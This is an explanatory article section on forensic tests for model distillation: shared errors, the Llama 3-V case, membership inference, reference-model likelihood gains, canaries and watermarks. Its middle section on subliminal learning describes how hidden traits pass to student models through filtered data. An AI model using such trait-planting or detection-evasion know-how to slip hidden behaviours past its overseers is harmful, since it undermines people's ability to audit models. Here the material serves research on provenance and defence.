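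Even the ratio of 9 holds only if the questions are independent. If they came in groups of ten, with each group testing a single misconception, and the models matched on either all or none of each group, there would be only ten independent observations and the ratio would be about 1.2. If unrelated models as accurate as these two also matched 70% of the time, the ratio would be exactly 1, and the shared errors would be no evidence at all.

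An investigator can get stronger evidence by comparing the suspect with other models of similar accuracy and focusing on wrong answers that few of them give. On many questions, nearly all the models that fail give the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on Colombian law and found that those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Sharing such a common error with a suspected teacher is almost no evidence of distillation, but a shared wrong answer that only one in 100 comparable models gives could have a likelihood ratio as high as 100.

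On the HELM leaderboard, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, or all but about four of roughly 3,100. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. By comparison, two Llama models, one of which appears to build on the other, agreed on 97%. Ordinary shared training data is unlikely to explain the Google and Writer result, but distillation isn't the most natural explanation either, because students usually differ from their teachers more than this. The two names may have referred to nearly identical models, or the leaderboard's records may have contained an error.

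### The Llama 3-V affair

Shared mistakes helped to settle one prominent accusation. In May 2024, a team that included two Stanford students released Llama 3-V, a model that could interpret images. Users soon noticed that it resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. According to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024), the two had very similar structure and code, with some variables renamed. They also had the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), including special symbols that MiniCPM's developers had newly defined.

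ModelBest then confirmed that Llama 3-V could read characters from the Tsinghua bamboo slips, Chinese texts written more than 2,000 years ago, during the Warring States period. Llama 3-V also made the same mistakes as MiniCPM. According to SHINE's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*, Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua professor on the MiniCPM team, said the team had scanned and annotated the slips itself and never published the data. The two students apologized and admitted that "our architecture is very similar", according to the South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*.

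This quirk was so persuasive because the data behind it was private. Two models can learn the same misconception from the web, but these annotations were not available there. Reading the slips was also an unusual skill that had taken MiniCPM's developers months of manual work to create, and nothing suggested that the Llama 3-V team had done the same. Some ancient characters are easy to confuse, so a few shared misreadings alone would have been weaker evidence. Combined with the rare skill, they made an innocent common source unlikely.

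The slips suggested that Llama 3-V was derived from MiniCPM, but they didn't show how the Llama 3-V team had used it. The team could in principle have distilled MiniCPM by showing it pictures of the slips and training on its answers, but the matching code and tokenizer make weight reuse more likely. The evidence also depends on Liu's statement that the data was private, which the accuser would have to prove in a formal dispute.

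A company that suspects its model was distilled could look for similar cases in its unpublished training data. It would need a fact or skill that another model could learn only from its model's answers, and that a distiller's prompts would probably bring out. Such cases may be hard to find, which is one reason to plant errors deliberately.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A student can also inherit a trait from text that has no apparent connection to it. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers in the requested format. Then they fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining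 answers without telling it about cats. When asked for its favorite animal, the student may name cats far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and in a small Qwen model. They did not find it between models that started from different weights. Their theory explains why the starting point matters. A simplified version treats the trait as a small change $\Delta$ to the weights $\theta_0$ that teacher and student both start from. On a number prompt $x$, the teacher's output differs from the original model's by about $J(x)\Delta$, where $J(x)$ measures how sensitive the output is to each weight.

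Suppose the student starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. Its weights change by $\delta = \eta J(x)^\top J(x)\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

$$\Delta^\top \delta = \eta \lVert J(x)\Delta \rVert^2,$$

which is never negative. Learning the numbers therefore tends to move the student's weights toward the teacher's, and the love of cats can come along, although the formula does not guarantee that it will. If the student started from different weights, $\Delta$ would have no equivalent meaning for it and the argument would fail.

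This version assumes the trait is in the teacher's weights, but in the cat experiment it comes from an instruction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that such an instruction acts much like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to a model's internal activity, and that the student learns to reproduce this vector. Part of the direction is specific to each model, which would explain why the effect is weaker between different models.

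Subliminal learning can still occur where its effect is weaker. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested small open models that differed in their starting weights, training data, size or architecture. They trained control students on numbers from a teacher without the trait, then counted how many students of a biased teacher gave that teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than any control did.

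| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

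The effect can therefore occur without a matching base model, but it is then usually tiny. Even the larger effects between different Pythia models often appeared only after prolonged training that also damaged the student's general language ability. A distiller trying to build a useful model would avoid such training.

Preferences passed between models more consistently when the students learned from the teacher's token probabilities. With this method, they passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models with compatible tokenizers. But those probabilities can include animal names even when the training text does not. When Tang and colleagues excluded animal names from a version of this training, almost nothing passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. Someone distilling a closed model often has access only to its text, not its token probabilities.

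The effect is also unreliable between identical models. Nief and colleagues taught a Qwen student to favor wolves with its default instructions in place, which introduce it as Qwen. In their best run, it named wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same instructions and 12.9% without them. The rate before training was 8.9%. They found no effect in Llama 3.1 and concluded that subliminal learning was an artifact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

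In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute that conclusion. They found that other ways of limiting how far training changes a model also strengthen the effect, and so does using more distinct examples. The effect still depends heavily on the training method. After training on 25,800 number sequences, a Qwen student named cats 87% of the time with the smallest LoRA adapter and 3% of the time when all its weights were fine-tuned. An investigator who finds no inherited trait therefore cannot conclude that the student never trained on the teacher's text.

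A preference can pass from one model family to another more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. Draganov and colleagues introduced an experiment of this kind in 2026, calling it phantom transfer, and Feng and colleagues also studied it. A teacher with a hidden preference, such as for the United Kingdom, answers everyday questions, and a filter removes every answer that refers to it. Students from other model families can still pick up the preference. But people and language models can often spot subtle traces of it in the filtered answers, so the student may simply be learning from what the text implies. Other models may have picked up Claude's name from its style in much the same way.

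Subliminal learning is therefore little help in most accusations against rival developers. A company that trains its own base model and distills a competitor's text would probably inherit few traits this way, and a fondness for cats would be too common to identify the competitor. If a rare trait did pass through text that shows no trace of it, the investigator should also check whether the two models share a base, because the effect is strongest between models that do.

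## Testing how well the student predicts the teacher's text

Comparisons of style and shared mistakes rely on what the student writes. An investigator who can get the student's token probabilities can also give it text that the teacher wrote and measure how well it predicts that text. Training on a text makes that text and others like it more probable to the model, so a student should predict its teacher's writing unusually well. The hard part is estimating how well the student would have predicted that writing without training on the teacher's outputs.

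### Why a raw score misleads

This approach comes from membership inference, deciding from a model's behavior whether a particular example was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) studied it as a privacy threat in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, using hospital records among other data. They trained a second program to distinguish a model's predictions on its training examples from its predictions on new ones. With language models, the simplest method is to compute the log-likelihood of a text and treat a high value as a sign that the model trained on it.

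An investigator could adapt this to distillation by having every candidate teacher answer the same questions, then choosing the one whose answers have the highest average log-likelihood under the student. But short, formulaic steps will score well under almost any student. A rambling chain of thought with many second guesses may score badly even if the student was trained on thousands like it.

In a trial by Rawat and colleagues, the raw score identified the right teacher for only two of 19 students, while random guessing among the four candidates would get about five right. One common correction, averaging only the least probable tokens, also got two right. Another, adjusting for how much a compression program could shrink the text, got seven right, but these were the seven students of Meta's Llama, so naming Llama every time would have done just as well.

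### Subtracting an earlier version of the student

Rawat and colleagues' remedy is to subtract the score of the reference model, $R$, which here is a checkpoint (a saved version) of the student from before the suspected distillation. Suppose a candidate teacher answers prompt $x$ with a text $y$ of $n$ tokens. The average log-likelihood of that text under a model $M$ is

$$L_M(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_M(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

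The student's score can be split into two parts, $L_S(y) = L_R(y) + [L_S(y) - L_R(y)]$. The term $L_R(y)$ measures how predictable the text already was, which depends on how plainly the candidate writes and not on who taught the student. Removing it leaves the student's gain over the earlier checkpoint:

$$f(y) = L_S(y) - L_R(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \frac{p_S(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{p_R(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}.$$

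A positive gain means that the training between the two versions made the text more probable. For example, suppose that candidate A writes plain textbook steps and candidate B writes long, hesitant reasoning, with these average scores per token:

| Candidate | Student | Earlier checkpoint | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.60 | −0.65 | 0.05 |
| B | −0.90 | −1.30 | 0.40 |

The raw score suggests that A is the teacher, because A's −0.60 is higher than B's −0.90, but the gain suggests B. A's gain of 0.05 means that its tokens became about 5% more probable on average (a geometric average), while B's gain of 0.40 means that its tokens became about 49% more probable. A's text was already easy for the student to predict before the training, and its score hardly changed.

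The subtraction does not remove every effect unrelated to the teacher. For example, training on any mathematics would probably raise the scores of every candidate's mathematical reasoning. Comparing the candidates with one another helps, since a general improvement should raise all their scores by similar amounts. But neither the subtraction nor the comparison distinguishes a teacher from closely related models.

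### Trials on students with known teachers

Rawat and colleagues trained the 19 students themselves. They used four base models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, from Meta, Google and Alibaba, and three teachers: Llama-3.3-70B, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Each student learned from one teacher's answers to about 1,000 problems from either OpenMathInstruct-2 or s1. This produced 24 students, and the researchers kept the 19 that did better at mathematics than their base models.

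The researchers then tested each student with problems from the other collection, because a real investigator usually wouldn't know the distiller's prompts. The reference model was the student's own base model. The fourth candidate was Google's Gemma-3-27B, which had taught none of the students. They cut every answer to 2,048 tokens so that differences in length would not make the task too easy.

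| Method | Llama's 7 students | Qwen's 6 students | GPT-OSS's 6 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log-likelihood | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-likelihood adjusted for compression | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Least probable tokens only | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared word sequences | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Similarity of meaning | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Gain over the reference model | 7 | 6 | 6 |

The reference-based method was right every time, and again for all 19 students when the researchers used programming questions instead of mathematics. They tried two ways of combining the results from different prompts and reported whichever was more accurate, which could slightly inflate any method's accuracy. But the reference-based method also succeeded in at least 99.9% of the comparisons between individual scores, so this choice does not explain its lead.

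The method correctly identified R1 as the teacher of all seven of R1's students in a test that was harder because other people had trained and released those models. DeepSeek had distilled six of them, and another team had trained the seventh, s1.1-32B, on R1's outputs. The researchers did not know how DeepSeek had prompted R1 or filtered its answers. The ten candidate teachers included R1, three Claude models, and OpenAI's o1 and o3.

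The method failed completely on R1's final answers alone. Random guessing would have been right 10% of the time, so removing the traces did more than weaken the signal. R1's responses to s1 problems averaged 5,086 words with the trace and 284 without it. Its students had learned to begin with a long trace, so distillation may have made a final answer immediately after the question less probable. Llama writes no separate trace, but the method identified it from its answers because its students had learned from those answers. The test therefore seems to need text in the same form as the student's training data, and the investigator may not know that form if the teacher is closed.

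Unusual prompts cause a similar mismatch. Rawat and colleagues had Llama answer with a special template that changes its style, trained four students on the results, and tested them with Llama's ordinary answers. The method identified the teacher of only two students. Adding a few of the student's own answers to the start of each candidate's prompt, so that the candidates would imitate the student's format, raised the number to three. Four students are too few to show how well this remedy works, but the failure matters because a distiller can choose any prompt.

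The choice of reference model also matters. For a student built on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and taught by GPT-OSS, the method worked when the reference was a Llama model trained to follow instructions, but failed completely when it was a base model without this training. With the base model as reference, the gain included everything the student had learned from instruction tuning, which probably outweighed what it had learned from GPT-OSS.

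Jang and colleagues retested Rawat and colleagues' method on the twelve descendants of R1 that they also used to test SCOUT. With the original base models as references, it named R1 for all twelve on both sets of mathematics prompts. On conversation prompts, it named R1 for none of the twelve with one set and for four with the other. On the second set, adding prompts made the results worse, which suggests a consistent bias rather than random noise. The references were base models specialized for mathematics, so learning to hold a conversation may have changed the students' predictions more than R1's style did.

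Jang and colleagues also tried using R1's direct students as the references. On mathematics prompts, the method then identified R1 for only three of the twelve descendants, because the subtraction removed most of what the descendants had learned from R1. If a developer has published only versions of a model made after the distillation, an investigator may unknowingly use one as the reference and miss the distillation.

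### Deciding whether distillation occurred

The highest-ranked candidate may not be the teacher, because the teacher may be missing from the list or there may have been no distillation. Rawat and colleagues therefore also look at the margin $\delta$, the difference between the average gains of the two highest-ranked candidates. In the example above, it is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35. A large margin suggests that the student learned from the top candidate, while a small one suggests that the ranking is due to chance. The investigator has to set the threshold $\tau$ that separates large margins from small ones.

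The researchers tested all 19 students on each collection of problems, once with the true teacher on the list and once without it. This gave 76 decisions, half of which should have been positive. The seven released students of R1 gave another 28.

| Students used to set the threshold | Students tested | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| All 19 controlled students | The same 19 | 65 of 76 (85.5%) |
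| All 19 controlled students | Seven released students of R1 | 15 of 28 (53.6%) |
| Controlled students with other base models | Controlled students with an unseen base model | 63 of 76 (82.9%) |
| Controlled students with other teachers | Controlled students with an unseen teacher | 46 of 76 (60.5%) |
| Six released students of R1 | The seventh | 26 of 28 (92.9%) |

The threshold that best fitted the controlled students, 0.067, did barely better than chance on the released models. Most of the errors there were probably false alarms, because the threshold was too low. When the researchers reset it using other students of R1, it rose to 0.176 in the one case for which they give a figure.

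The right threshold depends more on the teacher than on the student. Students of teachers that write out long reasoning show large margins, while Llama's students show small ones. The researchers' full test requires a statistically significant margin for the same teacher on both collections. It detected all twelve students of GPT-OSS and Qwen but only one of Llama's seven. A threshold low enough to detect Llama's students is too low for the other teachers' students. When GPT-OSS was missing from both the tuning data and the list of candidates, the test named the wrong teacher for four of GPT-OSS's six students.

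An accuser who owns the teacher can reduce this problem by distilling practice students from it and using them to set the threshold. The 82.9% figure is then more relevant than the 60.5%. But the accuser's practice students would probably be smaller and simpler than a competitor's finished model. The drop to 53.6% came from moving to real models and a new teacher at the same time, so it is unclear how much practice students would help.

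The full test did better on R1's seven released students when the researchers set the threshold for each student using the other six. It detected all but s1.1-32B, whose margin on one collection was only 0.105. When R1 was missing from the list, the test identified no other model as the teacher. All seven students had the same teacher, so this result doesn't show how the test would perform with a different one.

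In their retest, Jang and colleagues found more errors. They trained one group of 19 students on mathematics and another on conversation, and the test detected the teachers of 11 mathematics students and 13 conversation students. They then removed the true teacher from the list. With a threshold tuned on other students of the same teacher, the test identified a wrong teacher for three mathematics students and five conversation students. With a threshold tuned only on other teachers' students, it did so for 10 and 12.

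### A test for o1's characters

OpenAI's o1 and o3 use unusually many characters outside ASCII, the basic set of 128 characters. Rawat and colleagues based a separate test on this. They wrote each of o1's answers in two forms, one with the original characters and one with a code in place of each non-ASCII character, so that a bullet point became "\u2022". They then measured the student's gain over its reference model on each form and subtracted the gain on the coded form from the gain on the original. The difference should be positive if the student learned o1's characters.

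Four students that the researchers had distilled from o1 had gaps between 0.057 and 0.073. Nine Llama and Gemma models that they did not expect to have learned from o1 had gaps between −0.073 and 0.037. The two ranges did not overlap, but three of the nine models also had gaps significantly above zero, so statistical significance alone is a poor guide. The researchers used only 100 prompts from one collection and regard the result as a cue that needs other evidence to support it.

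DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of 0.937, about 13 times the largest gap among the known students of o1. The size of the gap depends heavily on the reference model, so this does not mean that R1 learned 13 times as much from o1. GPT-OSS-120B had a gap of 0.83 with GPT-2 XL, a much older OpenAI model, as the reference, but 0.32 with the closely related GPT-OSS-20B. R1's reference was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, an earlier and much smaller base model, so some of R1's gap could come from ordinary improvements in handling symbols and mathematical notation.

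### Three models with disputed origins

Rawat and colleagues also applied their main test to three models whose teachers are unknown. The best case is QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in March 2025. Its reference was a preview version from November 2024, and R1 came out between the two, in January 2025. R1 ranked first among the candidate teachers on both collections of problems, well ahead of the second. This is consistent with Alibaba having trained QwQ on R1's text after the preview. The dates also rule out the preview having learned from the released R1, but they do not show whether Alibaba queried R1 itself.

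For R1, the method ranked o1 and the QwQ preview near the top. This result is weaker because the reference was a base model, and using a base model as the reference failed completely in the trial with GPT-OSS's student. o1's full reasoning traces were also unavailable, so its position in the ranking is hard to interpret.

The GPT-OSS result shows how easily the test could point to the wrong teacher. With GPT-2 XL as the reference, R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest, which at face value would suggest that OpenAI had distilled Chinese models. Rawat and colleagues suggest that R1, QwQ and GPT-OSS may resemble one another because all three learned from o1. The test ranks o1 low because its original traces are hidden. The researchers describe these three findings as "preliminary exploration rather than evidence sufficient to support definitive conclusions".

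One of the six authors works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, and the project received gifts from OpenAI, Ai2 and Apple. This is a reason for caution, particularly about the R1 finding. But the researchers published their code, reported a result awkward for OpenAI, and described the test's failures in detail. Jang and colleagues also reproduced the test's success on mathematics prompts.

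The method needs the probabilities that the student and the reference each assign to every token of a text they did not write. If the student is closed, its interface must return probabilities for such text, not just for the tokens the student generates. The accused company could therefore block the test by withholding those probabilities or an earlier checkpoint.

### Other tests based on probabilities

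Sometimes an investigator knows which questions a distiller may have used but not what the teacher answered. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* proposes a test for this case, called token probability deviation, which turns the student's unusual confidence on questions from its training data into a score. The researchers have the student answer a question, always taking the most probable token, and examine the first $M$ tokens. Each token with a probability $p_i$ below a reference value $\tau$ has a deviation of $d_i = \tau - p_i$. The score is the average over the $E$ tokens below that value:

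$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \max(0, \tau - p_i)^{\alpha}.$$

The main experiments used $M = 300$, $\tau = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.6$. Suppose an answer had only four tokens, with probabilities of 1.00, 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60. The three deviations are 0.01, 0.10 and 0.40. Raising these to the power 0.6 gives about 0.06, 0.25 and 0.58, which average about 0.30. A lower score suggests that the question was in the training data.

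The researchers fine-tuned Qwen models on part of each of three distillation datasets and tested them on questions from both the used and unused parts. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the s1 dataset, the AUC was 0.918. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unused questions, the test caught 47% of used ones. On the other two datasets, the AUC for the same base model was only 0.728 and 0.649. Methods that scored the question's own tokens performed close to chance throughout, probably because the student had learned to write the answers but not the questions.

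This test could help a company that has logged a suspect's unusual prompts. It shows whether the student trained on those prompts, but not which model answered them. A developer could have had another model, or people, answer the same prompts.

*Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) estimates how likely the student's text would be if each family of models had written it, so it doesn't need the student's probabilities. The method attributed two students of GPT to GPT, although one was built on Qwen and the other on Llama, which suggests it was detecting more than the base model. For released models with no known teacher, though, its results show only which family a model most resembles.

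*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect distillation in image models. The method uses a student's weights to generate artificial images that the student would classify with confidence, then compares the student's outputs with those of each candidate teacher. With 100 images, it identified the right teacher among four for up to 89% of small classifiers. But when matching the teacher counted for less than half of the training objective, a student could be no closer to its teacher than to an unrelated model with the same architecture. The paper leaves language models to future work, but a competitor who mixes a little distilled text into a lot of other data might be similarly hard to catch.

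### The argument against membership inference as proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that no test of this kind can provide convincing evidence against a large commercial model. A convincing test needs a low false positive rate, meaning that it would rarely flag the same model if the developer had trained it without the text in question. To measure that rate, someone would have to retrain the model many times without the text, which requires the rest of the training data, the exact training procedure and enough money for the repeated training runs.

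Researchers have tried to estimate the false positive rate from a single finished model, using other texts that it could not have seen. Articles written after the model's training ended meet that condition, but they mention new people and events, so the model will predict them less well than older articles whether or not it trained on the older ones. Even perfectly matched articles could give the wrong rate. Suppose a training procedure has a 50% chance of producing a model that predicts one particular article well, though the article is not in its data, and that every such model predicts the comparison articles poorly. The comparison would suggest a false positive rate of zero, when the true rate for that article is 50%.

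Another approach is to compare only texts from just before and just after the training cutoff. This reduces the difference in subject matter, but it works only for text from that short period. Developers may also have collected a source months before the official cutoff, or added later data without announcing it.

An author's unpublished drafts are not a fair comparison for the published text, because publication changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with *Harry Potter*. Suppose that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because it would have trained on reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages about him.

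Earlier papers had raised related objections. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that such tests often mistake close neighbors of a training example for the example itself. They suggested that an accused company could use this to discredit an auditor before a judge or jury. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) also takes the model owner's side and examines how to contest a claim. In distillation, the neighbors are texts by models related to the teacher, and the large amount of chatbot text on the web corresponds to the fan pages.

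Zhang and colleagues do accept some kinds of proof. Suppose an owner picks a text at random from a set of $N$ equally likely alternatives, and the choice has no effect on the model. The chance that this text is among the $k$ alternatives to which the model assigns the highest probability is then at most $k/N$. Owners can set up this test by planting random strings or watermarks. Zhang and colleagues also accept verbatim extraction, in which a short prompt makes the model reproduce a long and unpredictable passage. Too many other continuations are possible for this to happen by luck. Extraction would show that a student had trained on a passage by the teacher, but not how its developer got the passage.

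The method of Rawat and colleagues does not fully answer the argument. Its p-values are tiny because it puts many prompts to one student. The false positive rate is how often the test would wrongly flag students trained without that teacher's text, and putting more prompts to one student gives no information about those others. The reference model is only one such model, and it has had less training than the accused model. The trials with the true teacher removed come closer to measuring this rate, because they count errors across separately trained students. But they cover only small students of a few known teachers, and the rate changed sharply with the teacher and the threshold.

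Chen and Du's test addresses the argument more directly by creating the innocent models that Zhang and colleagues say are missing. It ranks the suspect against 50 models trained without the teacher. *Leaky Students* (2026), a study of which examples a distilled model trained on, similarly trains eight reference models without any of the examples in question. The resulting error rates apply to a real suspect only if the investigator can copy its base model and the rest of its training closely enough.

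How feasible it is to measure the test's false alarm rate depends on how the student was trained. If a company fine-tuned a public base model, an investigator can train the same base many times on text from sources other than the teacher and count how often the test wrongly flags the result. The investigator would still have to guess what other data the company used, but the cost would be manageable. If the company trained its own large model from scratch, as the most prominent accused developers do, the objection that nobody can afford the comparison still mostly holds.

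A provider with complete logs may also be able to test whether the student favors the exact answers that the suspect received. Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so each logged answer is one of many that the teacher could have given. If the provider still has the same version of the teacher, it can generate 999 more answers to the same prompt with the same settings, then rank all 1,000 by the probability that the student assigns to them. A student that never trained on the logged answer should not favor it over the new ones, so the chance that it ranks first is at most one in 1,000. This follows from the reasoning of Zhang and colleagues, provided that the answer never appeared elsewhere. However, a student that had learned the teacher's general style might predict all 1,000 answers about equally well, so a test on one prompt could easily miss real distillation.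 The provider would probably have to combine results from many logged answers, and would still need access to the student's token probabilities.

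## Marks planted in the teacher's outputs beforehand

A teacher's developer can make copying much easier to prove by marking the outputs before anyone copies them. Long before language models, some publishers of maps and directories marked their works by adding a few false entries.

### False entries and canaries

The best-known example comes from *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (US Supreme Court, 1991). Rural, a Kansas telephone company, refused to license its customer listings to Feist, which published a larger regional directory, but Feist used them anyway. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's white pages, 1,309 were identical to Rural's. Most of these matches are weak evidence of copying, since both directories listed the same people, but four were for people Rural had invented. Rural still lost, because the Court held that its names, towns and numbers were not original enough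 for copyright.

Planted facts can also become true. In the 1930s the mapmaker General Drafting put an invented town called Agloe on its map of New York State. As the story is usually told, Agloe later appeared on a Rand McNally map, and Rand McNally could credibly deny copying it because someone had built a store at the spot and named it after the town on General Drafting's map.

The equivalent for language models is a canary, a unique random string or false fact whose later appearance reveals copying. If the owner draws the canary at random, an investigator can calculate the chance that a model not distilled from the teacher would produce it. This is an advantage over accidental errors, for which the investigator has to estimate that chance.

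Suppose a provider invents a mountain village and picks its founding year, patron saint, main export and local dish, each at random from 20 equally likely options. A model that has never encountered the village has one chance in 160,000 of guessing all four, even if it strongly favors certain answers, because the provider's draw did not depend on the model's tendencies. The provider can therefore calculate the false positive rate without retraining the model on data that excludes the canary.

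Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, developed invented entities of this kind for copyright holders who want to mark their documents. Developers' data filters can catch strings of random characters, but plausible prose about an invented entity is harder to spot. Models memorized the invented facts, especially when the passages were longer, appeared more often, and gave the entity more varied attributes. The method is more awkward for a company that sells answers than for one that publishes documents, because the company's model would have to tell customers things that aren't true. The distiller's prompts would also have to elicit the false facts.

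### A watermark in the choice of words

A watermark is carried by the many small choices of wording in any text, so it doesn't require false statements. Most research builds on a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023. The owner first generates a secret key, a long random number. Before the teacher writes each token, a program combines the key with the preceding token or tokens and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into favored tokens and the rest. The division looks random to outsiders, but anyone with the key can recreate it.

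The program then adds a constant $\delta$ to the score of every favored token, which multiplies the odds that the teacher will pick a favored token by $e^\delta$. With $\delta = 2$, the factor is about 7.4, which raises a combined probability of 0.50 for the favored tokens to 0.88, but raises one of 0.01 to only 0.07. Text with one obvious continuation, such as the answer after "2 + 2 =", therefore carries little of the mark.

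To test a text, the owner recreates the division at each position and counts the favored tokens. If a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is favored, $T$ tokens of unmarked text should contain about $\gamma T$ of them. The test measures the excess in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}},$$

where $G$ is the number of favored tokens. Suppose half the vocabulary is favored and a text of 400 tokens contains 240 favored ones. The expected number is 200 and the standard deviation is 10, so $z$ is 4. The p-value is about 0.00003, or one in 30,000.

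A constant bias can make the teacher's writing worse, so newer schemes keep the teacher's probabilities and change only the source of the randomness. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) builds on a scheme in which the key and the preceding tokens determine a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1 for every candidate token $v$. The teacher writes the token with the highest $R_v^{1/p_v}$, where $p_v$ is the token's ordinary probability.

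Suppose "cloudy" has probability $p = 0.7$ and draws the number $R = 0.5$, while "overcast" has $p = 0.3$ and draws $R = 0.9$. The values of $R^{1/p}$ are about 0.37 and 0.70, so the teacher writes "overcast", which has the higher value. Over many different contexts, it would still choose "overcast" 30% of the time. To detect the mark, the owner adds up $-\ln(1-R)$ for the tokens in the text. Each token contributes 1 on average in unmarked text, but "overcast" contributes 2.3 here.

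Claude's text now carries a watermark of this general type. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes it as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google developed and uses in Gemini. Anthropic adopted it to comply with European transparency law and does not present it as a defense against distillation. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, models launched in the EU on or after August 2, 2026 carry the mark from launch. Stellman's *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (2026) explains that most people still had no way to test for it in November. The mark contains no information about the user, so it could not show which account received a text.

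### How a student inherits the mark

A student that trains on watermarked text learns the watermark's bias. If favored tokens follow a certain pair of tokens unusually often in the teacher's text, the student learns to favor them after that pair too. It doesn't learn the bias for pairs that never appeared in its training data, because the key divides the vocabulary differently after each pair.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, showed that the traces of a watermark a student inherits from its teacher's outputs can reveal distillation. Their teacher, Llama-2-chat-7B, generated 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers with a watermark that favored a quarter of the vocabulary, chosen according to the previous two tokens. They then trained copies of an older model, Llama-1-7B, on mixtures of marked and unmarked text. The smallest amount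 of marked text they could detect depended on their access to the student and on whether they knew what text the distiller had received.

| Access to the student | Distiller's text known? | Marked share of training data | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Yes | 1% | Below $10^{-30}$ |
| Text only | Yes | 1% | Below $10^{-10}$ |
| Token probabilities | No | 5% | Below $10^{-5}$ |
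| Text only | No | 10% | Below $10^{-5}$ |

When the researchers could see the student's token probabilities, they fed it watermarked text and checked whether its predictions for the next token were among those the watermark favors. This recreated the contexts in which the student could have learned the bias. When they could see only the student's text, they had to prompt it and wait for such contexts to come up. They generated about 1.5 million tokens and scored 600,000 of them, counting only tokens that followed pairs found in the teacher's watermarked text.

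These p-values are reliable only if the test excludes phrases that the student repeats from its prompt. The prompts in the text-only test contain the watermark, so a student that repeats them will produce favored tokens even if it never trained on marked text. When Sander and colleagues tested innocent models without excluding these repetitions, the average p-value was below $10^{-30}$, which would wrongly indicate that the models had trained on marked text. After they excluded the repetitions, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for an innocent model.

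### Antidistillation fingerprinting

Ordinary watermarks were designed to identify text, and students learn them only as a side effect. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) describes a mark designed for students to learn. The teacher's owner can't know which base model a distiller will use, so the method uses a proxy model to estimate how a student would respond to training.

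At each position, the method asks how much training the proxy on a given token would raise the total probability it gives to favored tokens. Calculating this exactly would be far too slow, since it requires a separate computation for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers therefore assume that training affects each token's score equally and independently. They prove that this is exact when only the proxy's final layer is trainable; otherwise it is an approximation. The adjustment for token $t$ then becomes

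$$\Delta_t = q_t\,(\mathbb{1}[t \in S] - L), \qquad L = \sum_{v \in S} q_v.$$

Here $q_t$ is the proxy's probability for the token, $S$ is the set of favored tokens, and $\mathbb{1}[t \in S]$ is 1 for a favored token and 0 otherwise. The teacher adds $\lambda\Delta_t$ to the token's score, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the mark.

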